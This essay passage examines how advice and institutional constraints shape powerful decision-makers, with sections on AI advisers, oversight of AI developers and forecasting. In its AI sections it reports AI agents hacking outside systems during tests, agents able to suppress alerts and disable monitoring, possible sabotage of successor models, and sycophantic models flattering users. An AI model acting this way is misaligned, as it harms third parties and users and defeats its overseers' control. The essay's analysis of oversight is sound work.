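Adoption depended on whether the city already sent the letter, and the strength of the evidence made hardly any difference. Where a letter already existed, someone only had to change the wording, and the improved version went out with the next batch. Otherwise, someone had to arrange for a new letter every year, and usually nobody did. Researchers and members of the Behavioural Insights Team had predicted that adoption would be 11 percentage points higher for existing letters than for new ones, but the actual difference was 55 points.

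DellaVigna and colleagues checked other explanations. Cost was not the main obstacle, because the gap was almost as large for emails, which cost nearly nothing to send. Nor had staff forgotten the results, as 14 of the 15 who said they remembered them recalled them correctly. When asked why their cities had dropped messages that worked, staff said it would have helped most if their leaders had made adoption a priority. Altogether, the cities achieved about a third of the improvement that their own findings made possible.

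These officials already knew which letters worked, but their organisation had no routine for acting on that knowledge. This suggests that advisers should try to inform decisions an institution already has to make. The results of a safety test, for example, are more likely to matter if they feed into a release review that happens anyway than if they arrive as a separate report.

Disappointing evidence can also make policymakers less willing to seek more. Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme corrected their views when the results disappointed them, but then wanted fewer experiments. An adviser who is right about bad news may therefore find it harder to get policymakers to listen the next time.

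### Better tools for bad aims

All three groups of researchers studied goals that few people would object to, such as collecting taxes and treating sick children. Advice is more dangerous when the person receiving it has bad aims. People who work on improving institutions therefore distinguish two approaches. Value-neutral improvement makes an institution better at achieving its aims, whatever they are, for example through forecasting or clearer data. Value-oriented improvement also takes into account what those aims are. It may involve helping only institutions with good aims, or trying to change the aims of other institutions.

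A simple model shows why the difference matters:

benefit = aims × decision quality × power

Even when most institutions are benign, a value-neutral tool can make things worse if the harmful ones are powerful enough. Suppose that institutions' aims are scored from −1 (to do as much harm as possible) to 1 (to do as much good as possible), that nine institutions score 0.2 and a tenth scores −0.9, and that a new forecasting tool raises everyone's decision quality by 0.1. If each institution has one unit of power, the nine together add 9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18 and the tenth subtracts 0.09, so the tool does good overall. If the tenth has three units of power, it subtracts 0.27 and the tool does harm overall.

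The tool would do more good if benign institutions adopted it first. This could happen if its makers mostly know well-meaning people, but many well-meaning institutions are slow to change and many harmful ones are efficient.

There is some evidence that training can change aims. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *Altruism in governance*, taught junior ministers in Pakistan about the usefulness of empathy and found that their altruism rose by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type, which looks more like concern for the recipient than a wish to appear generous. But somebody has to decide which aims to teach, and a government that can teach its officials empathy can also teach them loyalty. Value-oriented improvement therefore brings back the problem of choosing the wise.

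In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik argues that people with very different values can all benefit if everyone becomes more reflective. In an arms race, each side hurries to build something that can win, even if it is much worse than what that side really wants. With more time and understanding, the sides can look for a compromise they all prefer. He therefore favours the social sciences, philosophical education and better institutions for cooperation over faster technology. He imagines medieval people developing technology so fast that they came close to building general AI. Their ideas and institutions would have improved too, but not enough to make up for the centuries of learning they had missed.

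Tomasik gives good counterexamples to his own argument. Suppose that one Stone Age tribe wants to leave nature untouched and another wants to develop it. If neither can do much, the first tribe gets its way by default, so making both wiser could leave the first worse off, though they might also use their wisdom to agree on limited development. Tomasik also suspects that shelters to help humanity recover from a global disaster would lead to more suffering, by making it likelier that people eventually settle space. If ten people work for shelters and one works against them, the net effort is nine. If a hundred times as many people are educated in the same proportions, the net effort is 900, so the minority loses more ground even though its share of the population is the same.

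He also has doubts about forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, because they could speed up technology and armies could use them. Reflection could also backfire if only careful people took it up, because slowing down to think would make them less likely to win the race against reckless people.

His argument is a good reply for changes that reach a whole society, but such changes lack much of what made advising attractive. A liberal education takes years and a change in a culture's outlook may take generations, while the people who decide about the next AI model need help within weeks. The help that can reach them that quickly is mostly briefings and forecasts, which can also serve bad aims.

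### Two advisory bodies that lost their place

Governments have tried to give expert advisers a permanent role. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of leading scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Like the atomic scientists who had advised on the bomb in 1945, its members had access to the people in charge but could not overrule them.

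President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, officially to streamline his staff. His administration had wanted to subsidise a supersonic airliner, but a 1969 review chaired by Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, recommended ending the support. The White House kept the report from the public. Garwin then testified against the aircraft before Congress, which cut off the money in 1971. Several scientists who had served earlier presidents also spoke publicly against Nixon's planned missile defences. Nixon had good reason to feel threatened, since a scientist with White House standing had helped to defeat one of his policies. Better information can threaten people in power when it contradicts them and becomes public.

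Congress created its own body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office, which tried to set out options without recommending one. It produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to the reliability of missile defence software. The Republicans who won both houses in 1994 had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office, which cost about $22 million a year, was easy to cut. Critics said its reports took too long to be useful and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it.

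Neutrality did not save the office, and may have left it with few supporters. It worked mainly for the chairs of congressional committees, and the Democrats who had held those posts lost them all in 1995. Congress closed the office, which most members could do without. Nixon had earlier closed a committee that had embarrassed him. Neither body had any protection once the people it advised stopped wanting it. An advisory body has to be useful enough for politicians to want it, yet able to tell them things they don't want to hear.

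### AI advisers

AI could make advice cheap enough for every official and voter, according to *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by the political economist who wrote *The Enlightened Absolutists*. The essay compares AI to the printing press, which made information cheap, and argues that AI can also find and analyse information for people. It cites research which found that where American newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and the politicians worked harder. An AI system could give everyone such coverage by following school board meetings, pointing out decisions that affect a particular family and tracking what the family's representatives do between elections. Officials already use these tools. One congressman told the essay's author that Claude was invaluable for outlining legislation.

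One anecdote is weak evidence about whether the legislation was any better. A field experiment on business decisions gives more reason to worry. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya over five months. A random group could ask an assistant based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for business advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard printed guide. On average the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profit, but it improved results by about 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well and worsened them by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly.

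The researchers first thought that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. In a later version of the paper, they concluded that both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. This closely matches what Machiavelli predicted. The assistant offered several ideas, and an owner needed good judgement to pick the right one. A newer model than GPT-4 might make fewer bad suggestions, but its users would still have to choose among the good ones.

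Machiavelli's chapter is mainly about flatterers, and AI systems flatter too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and co-authors found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those given flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those given advice without flattery. The flattered participants also rated the advice as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use the system again.

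These were ordinary people with private quarrels, and an official may have staff who can correct a bad impression. But powerful people are used to agreement, so they may find flattery harder to notice. Companies that sell AI advice also have a commercial reason to supply what users prefer. This weakens Leong's hope for a wisdom explosion, because users may not be able to tell a tool that makes them wiser from one that only pleases them.

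The political economist's own experiments found other faults. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models had access to the party's website but to very little from established newspapers. When he used AI to recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals, its advice matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse it. Anyone who drafts laws could exploit that weakness. He proposes better tests of how models handle political questions, deals that give AI systems access to good journalism, and trials in settings where mistakes would do little harm.

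He also asks what happens when a citizen tells an AI agent to complain about the company that runs it. The company can alter the agent at any time, so the agent might serve the company instead. This is where Machiavelli's exception applies, since a ruler who lets one able adviser run everything may do well for a while, but whoever controls the adviser then controls the state. The essay suggests a legal duty to the user, with technical checks that would expose a breach. Advice on this scale would also need constraints on the adviser.

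### Do poor decision-makers gain less?

The studies of officials partly contradict Machiavelli. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that the session worked better for some kinds of mayor than for others, although younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues found similar effects for officials with high and low mathematics scores. These trials did not measure wisdom directly, and education and mathematical ability are not the same as wisdom. Still, if only the ablest people could use advice, the effects would probably have differed between these groups.

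The most likely explanation for the difference from Kenya is the kind of advice given. The Brazilian mayors heard about one cheap policy that had worked elsewhere and only had to agree to it, while the Kenyan owners had to sort through many suggestions for their own business. Machiavelli's view seems to hold for advice that the listener has to sift, but not for a single tested proposal. A weak incumbent can therefore gain a good deal from an adviser who brings one well-tested measure that fits an existing routine.

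Earlier trials can rarely settle decisions about new technology. For example, when a company's safety staff think a model is too dangerous to release and its engineers think the tests are misleading, the person in charge has to decide which group to believe.

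## The case for constraining whoever holds power

Someone who must choose between two groups of experts will sometimes believe the wrong one, even when well briefed. A binding rule, such as one that stops a release when a test fails, limits the damage from such mistakes. The argument for such rules predates modern democracy, and one of its earliest advocates served kings.

### Planning for average rulers

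In chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi*, Han Fei, a prince of the Chinese state of Han who died in 233 BC, makes the case for constraining whoever holds power. The chapter is a debate about whether good order depends on a ruler's virtue or on the authority of his position. A critic says the state needs a worthy ruler, because position helps good and bad rulers alike, and giving it to a bad one is like giving wings to a tiger.

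Han Fei replies that great sages and great tyrants each appear about once in a thousand generations. Almost every ruler is somewhere in between, and law should serve these average rulers, who can keep order if they hold to it. A state that waits for a sage will have a thousand generations of disorder for one of order, while a state that relies on law can expect the reverse. He compares waiting for a sage to waiting for a good swimmer from Yue, on the distant coast, to save a man drowning in central China. He adds that nobody needs a legendary charioteer to cover a thousand li in a day, because ordinary drivers can do it with fresh horses every fifty li (about 20 kilometres).

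Han Fei's law binds officials and subjects, but the ruler makes it and nobody can enforce it against him. Han Fei also accepts that his system will allow one generation of misrule in a thousand. That is too many if one bad ruler, or one careless company, can do something irreversible.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wanted limits on the powerful. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he endorses the maxim that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only about his own interest. He admits this is false of most individuals, but he argues that people behave worse in politics than in private life because they act in groups. Concern for reputation restrains someone who acts alone, but it weakens once his party will approve of whatever helps the party. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most members, the whole assembly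 acts as if nobody in it cared about the public.

Hiring conscientious people may not be enough to make a company act well. Colleagues may admire each other for decisions that help the company, and they can outvote anyone who still objects.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison explains how to make self-interested officials check one another: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch of government gets the means to resist the others, and its officials have a personal motive to use them because their importance depends on their branch's powers. Each branch should also have as little say as possible in the appointment and pay of the other branches' officials. Madison expects the legislature to dominate, so he divides it into two houses and supports a presidential veto. He still regards elections as the main control on government and calls the rest "auxiliary precautions".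 His design can work without wise officials, but it needs officials who defend their own branch. It weakens when they care more about a party that controls several branches.

Immanuel Kant rejects Plato's philosopher-kings in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thinks we should neither expect kings to become philosophers nor wish for it, because possessing power inevitably corrupts the free judgement of reason. He thinks rulers should instead let philosophers speak publicly and listen to them. If Kant is right, the wiser group in the worked example would not keep its score of 0.8 after gaining more power. He also claims in the same essay that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent.

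In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argues that we should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He thinks Plato's question, "Who should rule?", is the wrong one because it invites answers such as "the best" or "the wisest", which hardly anyone disputes and which settle nothing. In his view, rulers have rarely been above average, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst ones while trying to get the best. He favours democracy, which he defines by citizens' ability to remove a government without bloodshed.

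### How constraints work

How much constraint someone needs depends on how much power they have. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) measures one party's power over another by its degree (how much it can affect them) and its scope (how much of their life it can affect). He also considers concentration, meaning how many people are subject to the same power. A company that can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one voter, but it could decide a close election. A regulator who looked only for serious harm to individuals would miss that collective effect.

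A veto lets one person or body stop another's decision. Its holder must be safe from retaliation and hear about the decision in time to stop it. A veto on an AI model may come too late if it applies only at release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and one of the two models involved was not public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. A model still used only inside the company could also sabotage its successor if it works against its developer.

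Separating functions means that the people who want something done are not the ones who judge whether it is safe, much as courts separate prosecutors from judges. The pay and careers of those who judge safety must not depend on their answer. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned management about poor monitoring of new models during tests, months before the July attack. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees said Greg Brockman, the company's president, was responsible for day-to-day security decisions. A separate safety office could have refused to hurry, but only if the president could not overrule it.

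Disclosure requires people with power to reveal what they do, so that others can respond. It depends on honest reports and readers who can act on them. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A duty to disclose achieves little when a company doesn't know what its systems are doing. OpenAI did not notice its agents' intrusions into the websites of two US agencies until researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found them.

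Outside auditors check whether those disclosures are true and complete. They need access, technical skill and freedom to publish, and should not depend on the company for money. Even a good audit changes nothing unless someone who can act on it reads it.

Removal takes power away from a person who has misused it. It requires a better replacement and someone with the right to dismiss the person in power, and it comes too late for harm that the replacement can't repair. In companies, the board usually has this right, though some AI companies have charters or trusts that change who chooses the board. Executives can also remove the people who watch them. NPR reported that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals,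 a safety employee whom the company can fire is in a weak position to overrule it.

All of these constraints assume that people hold the power. Lazar thinks an AI system itself very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise and is under nobody else's effective control. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and dividing power among all four on the model of a federal constitution. The proposal is mostly conceptual and assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

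Monitoring is a poor constraint on a system that can switch it off, and this is already a practical problem. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general says that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### What constraints cost

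Constraints bind good rulers as well as bad ones. Invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose that 10% of a company's major decisions are bad, that a good decision is worth 1, and that a bad one costs L. A veto blocks 60% of the bad decisions and, by mistake, 20% of the good ones. It is worth having if

0.1 × 0.6 × L > 0.9 × 0.2 × 1, so if L > 3

If a company is more careful and only 2% of its decisions are bad, the same veto is worth having only if a bad decision does more than about 16 times as much harm as a good one does good. Better judgement therefore weakens the case for a veto, and a careful developer is right to say that it loses more from strict rules than a reckless rival does. But when a decision could kill a great many people, the possible harm is far more than 16 times the ordinary benefit, so a veto over such decisions would be worth having even at a very careful company.

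Constraints can also cause deadlock. The table is based on the assumption that each veto holder judges independently, letting through 90% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones.

| Number of vetoes | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |

If equal numbers of good and bad proposals come forward, the first veto blocks five bad ones for every good one, but going from three vetoes to five blocks more good proposals than bad ones. In the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, every deputy had a veto that could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use it. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, four years before its neighbours finished dividing up the country.

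Audits and removal cause less deadlock than vetoes because a decision can go ahead while others examine it, but for the same reason they do not prevent the first mistake. Vetoes therefore make sense for a few irreversible steps, with audits and removal for the rest. Someone still has to decide which steps are irreversible, and people may disagree about that when the technology is new.

### Giving power to many AI systems

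Dispersing power avoids the need for a single overseer. In *Plural AI*, a November interview, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues for giving capable AI models to as many people as possible. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing how its government lied to its citizens.

Naam thinks AI is more like the printing press than nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Martin Luther later used them to break the Church's monopoly. Naam also argues that people need AI to defend their own computers. He expects intrusions to get worse at first, because attackers adapt faster, but defence to win in the long run. He thinks competition between companies with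 closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the danger further. He would like people to use each other's AI systems to check one another.

The alternative Naam fears is a "singleton", a single supreme AI whose builders are both the most trustworthy people and the first to succeed. His earlier post, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, puts the burden of proof on those who prefer this. He says the over-concentration of power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. A reader replied by asking him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

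Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar argument when they wrote that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They compared AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison supports stronger regulation than they may have meant, since drivers cannot opt out of traffic laws.

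In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and that restraint took hold after others acquired them. This is a single case, and the bombs went to a few governments, each of which could retaliate against the others. It provides little evidence about what would happen if a dangerous technology were given to millions of people, some of whom would be hard to identify after an attack.

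Whether dispersing power makes people safer depends mostly on whether defenders can stop the worst user. A bad book does limited damage before someone rebuts it, but if one person could start a pandemic with the help of an AI model, other people's access to similar models might not save the victims. Giving power to more people also makes it more likely that one of them misjudges and acts alone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

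Naam says he would change his mind if he "really believed" that an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. That condition is too narrow, because a model that helped a person cause a catastrophe would not meet it. Proof could also arrive too late, since a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A company that waits can still publish next year if the model turns out to be safe. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents attacked a company without human direction. This falls far short of Naam's condition, but it means runaway AI is no longer only a thought experiment.

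His hope that AI systems will check one another also depends on their having different weaknesses. OpenAI told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the problem behind the attack. If so, one company's model may miss faults in another's that it shares. The companies may also not remain strict rivals. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, whose decisions would include how companies report incidents.

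### Who can enforce the limits on AI developers?

Developers can ignore a rule that no one can enforce, much as they can ignore advice. By December 2026, both laws and voluntary promises limited frontier AI developers. The table sorts the main laws and promises by who could enforce them.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict access, fine companies |
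| California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws | State attorney general, through the courts | Seek orders to change practices and give up profits |
| Illinois SB 315 | State of Illinois | Hold developers to a legal duty of audit |
| White House accord | Nobody outside the companies | Criticise |
| Embedded evaluators | Mainly the companies that invite them | Publish findings, within agreed limits |

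The European Commission has the widest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with yearly sales of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. It might accept that fine to keep a lead, so the threat of losing European customers is probably stronger.

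The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October it was looking into the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, while lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

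In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Act exempts some research, and the attacks happened during tests, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act's strongest powers may not apply to the stage of development where the attacks began.

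On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without waiting for a law designed for AI agents. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says the suit singles it out and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

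Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. These are allegations, but they show why disclosure needs enforcement. A court can order a company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing. But courts are slow, and this suit began four months after the attack.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits that once depended on a developer's goodwill. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors are allowed to see.

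The White House accord, signed on 29 September by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has no such backing. It encourages companies to adopt internal controls, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor, who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this committee is each company's own board. Görgen, a critic of the accord, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions.

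The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Anthropic mentioned it when announcing its own. But the heads of both companies had promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before they signed, so we can't give the accord much of the credit.

The two companies have kept that promise to different degrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications and can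 ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Altman had also promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining a handful of models and the company's tests for faults such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar right to explain the limits of its work. thezvi notes that Apollo's team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the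 information or the team can establish it independently.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can raise them with the company. The public will not see them, even though one of the models behind the July attack was unreleased.

### Overseers who understand the technology

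Anthropic says that evaluators need independence from the company and expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. The same is true of regulators and judges. An official who can't tell a serious warning from a false alarm will block safe models or approve dangerous ones, whatever the law allows. Popper conceded the general point when he compared institutions to fortresses, which must be well designed and well manned.

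Constraining whoever holds power therefore requires empowering others to some degree. Somebody has to identify people with the right skill and judgement, then give them access to a company's secrets and perhaps a veto. This is safer than handing them the company. A foolish auditor may approve a bad release or delay a good one, but can't launch a model of their own. An overseer is also easier to replace than a ruler, provided the company being overseen doesn't choose the overseer.

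There may be few suitable overseers. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an error in its methods could affect the oversight of two leading developers. Expertise also makes overseers attractive to the companies they examine. *The Information*, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Governments have the same problem recruiting, because the people who best understand frontier models can usually earn far more by building them.

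## Whether good judgement can be recognised and survives power

A bad auditor does less harm than a bad ruler, but whoever appoints either has to recognise good judgement in advance and hope it lasts in office. Psychologists can now measure foresight, one part of judgement, fairly well. Researchers have had less success identifying good leaders, and some of the best-known experiments on how power changes people have failed to replicate.

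### Can anyone spot a good forecaster?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to predict events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports how well 284 of them did over almost 20 years. Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts answered each question by dividing ten points among three outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

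Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who knows that governments lose a third of elections, and says "one in three" every time, is well calibrated but can't tell which governments will lose.

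The average expert's forecasts were only slightly better than random guessing, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Tetlock told Lehrer in an interview that he had tested whether accuracy was linked to ideology, a PhD or past access to classified information, and that many such hypotheses failed. The most consistent predictor of accuracy was how people reasoned. Self-critical experts who drew on many ideas tended to forecast better than those who explained everything with one big idea. Tetlock also found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than the rest, so neither credentials nor fame is a good guide to who forecasts well.

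A track record is a better guide. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which several research groups forecast the same events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the possible outcomes of a question:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

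Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that giving even odds on every question in the second year would have scored 0.53, while the best forecaster, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14.

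After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports from Tetlock's later book that accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. With that correlation, someone two standard deviations above average in one year can expect to be 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 above it in the next, so roughly two thirds of an outstanding forecaster's lead lasts and the rest was luck. Most of the 30% who lost their status were probably still good forecasters.

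Some of the lasting accuracy may have come from the teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, the project's own account, reports that for two years in a row the superforecasters did not slip back towards the average, but by then they were working with other excellent forecasters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and question each other. A superforecaster who moves alone into an ordinary ministry may therefore do less well.

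When candidates have no track record, tests can help a little. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. The better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and they updated their forecasts more often.

### What a forecasting score leaves out

The tournament's questions were about events a few weeks to several months away, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). Many consequences of a new technology take longer to appear. Most of the questions were also about what would happen, whereas a decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each option and sees the result of only the one chosen.

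Brier scores hardly register errors about rare disasters. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected score is worse by only

2 × (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00016

The gap between Lorch's score and that of even odds was more than 2,000 times as large. There is a 90% chance that the catastrophe will not have happened after ten years, and the forecaster who dismissed it will then have a slightly better record. Yet misjudging such a risk is the kind of error that matters most with a technology that could do irreversible harm.

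The scores also don't measure a person's aims or whether they would act on an unwelcome forecast. A minister who changes their mind may lose an election, a risk that entrants in Tetlock's tournaments didn't face. Nobody gained power by doing well in those tournaments, but if high scores led to office, people with bad aims would practise for them too.

### Do better-qualified leaders govern better?

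Economists often judge leaders by economic growth, a crude measure of good government but one available for many countries over long periods. Simply comparing growth under more and less educated leaders would mislead, because a country might choose educated leaders when it is already doing well. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) therefore uses cases where leaders left office through natural death or terminal illness, since the timing of an illness has little to do with the economy. It adapts the method of *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005), which found that leaders affect growth, most strongly in autocracies with few constraints.

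Besley and his co-authors measured leaders' quality by their education, using data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004. Their main result, quoted in Roving Bandit's *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011), is that growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate degree, but by only 0.05 points after the death of a leader without one.

Illness makes the date of a leader's departure close to random, but not which leaders hold doctorates. Those who do may also have had richer parents, abler parties or better civil servants. In *What Good Is a College Degree?*, Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu (2016) used a lower bar, a college degree, and compared leaders on a wider set of outcomes: national economies, the work of members of the US Congress, and corruption that random audits had uncovered in Brazilian towns. Leaders with degrees did about as well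 as the others, or worse.

A postgraduate degree is rarer than a college degree and may be better evidence about its holder, so both findings could be right. But if education were a strong sign of good judgement, college graduates should have done better on at least some of those outcomes. It seems safer to treat a degree as weak evidence. *Do democracies select more educated leaders?* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2011) found that democracies are around 20% more likely than autocracies to select highly educated leaders, but this is less impressive if a degree is only weak evidence of good judgement.

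Results in office are not a much better guide. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate how much individual leaders contributed to growth. Few contributions were large enough to distinguish from chance, and a country's average growth during a leader's time in office was "largely useless" as a measure of that leader's effect. According to the paper, Jones and Olken's work implies that leaders' contributions vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points of growth. A change in the price of oil can easily hide a difference of that size. A president governing one country for a few years also produces far fewer results to score than a forecaster who answers dozens of questions a year.

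Sweden offers a better measure, because the state tested many of its politicians long before they entered politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses the results of military service tests that men took at 18, including an intelligence test and a psychologist's rating of their capacity to lead. For both sexes, it also compares each person's earnings with those of others of similar age, education and occupation.

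On average, politicians scored higher than the people they represented. They also tended to be more able than their own siblings, so coming from clever families does not explain the difference. Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians came from all social classes in remarkably even proportions, with at best a weak trade-off between competence and representation.

The Swedish evidence counts against Plato's claim that a contest for the people's favour puts the wrong person in charge. Swedish voters and parties picked able people without giving extra votes to the educated, as Brennan's epistocracy might. But Sweden is a rich country with strong parties, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Nor does any of the three measures show whether a politician's aims are sound, and an able politician may be good at winning support for a foolish policy.

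### Experiments on power

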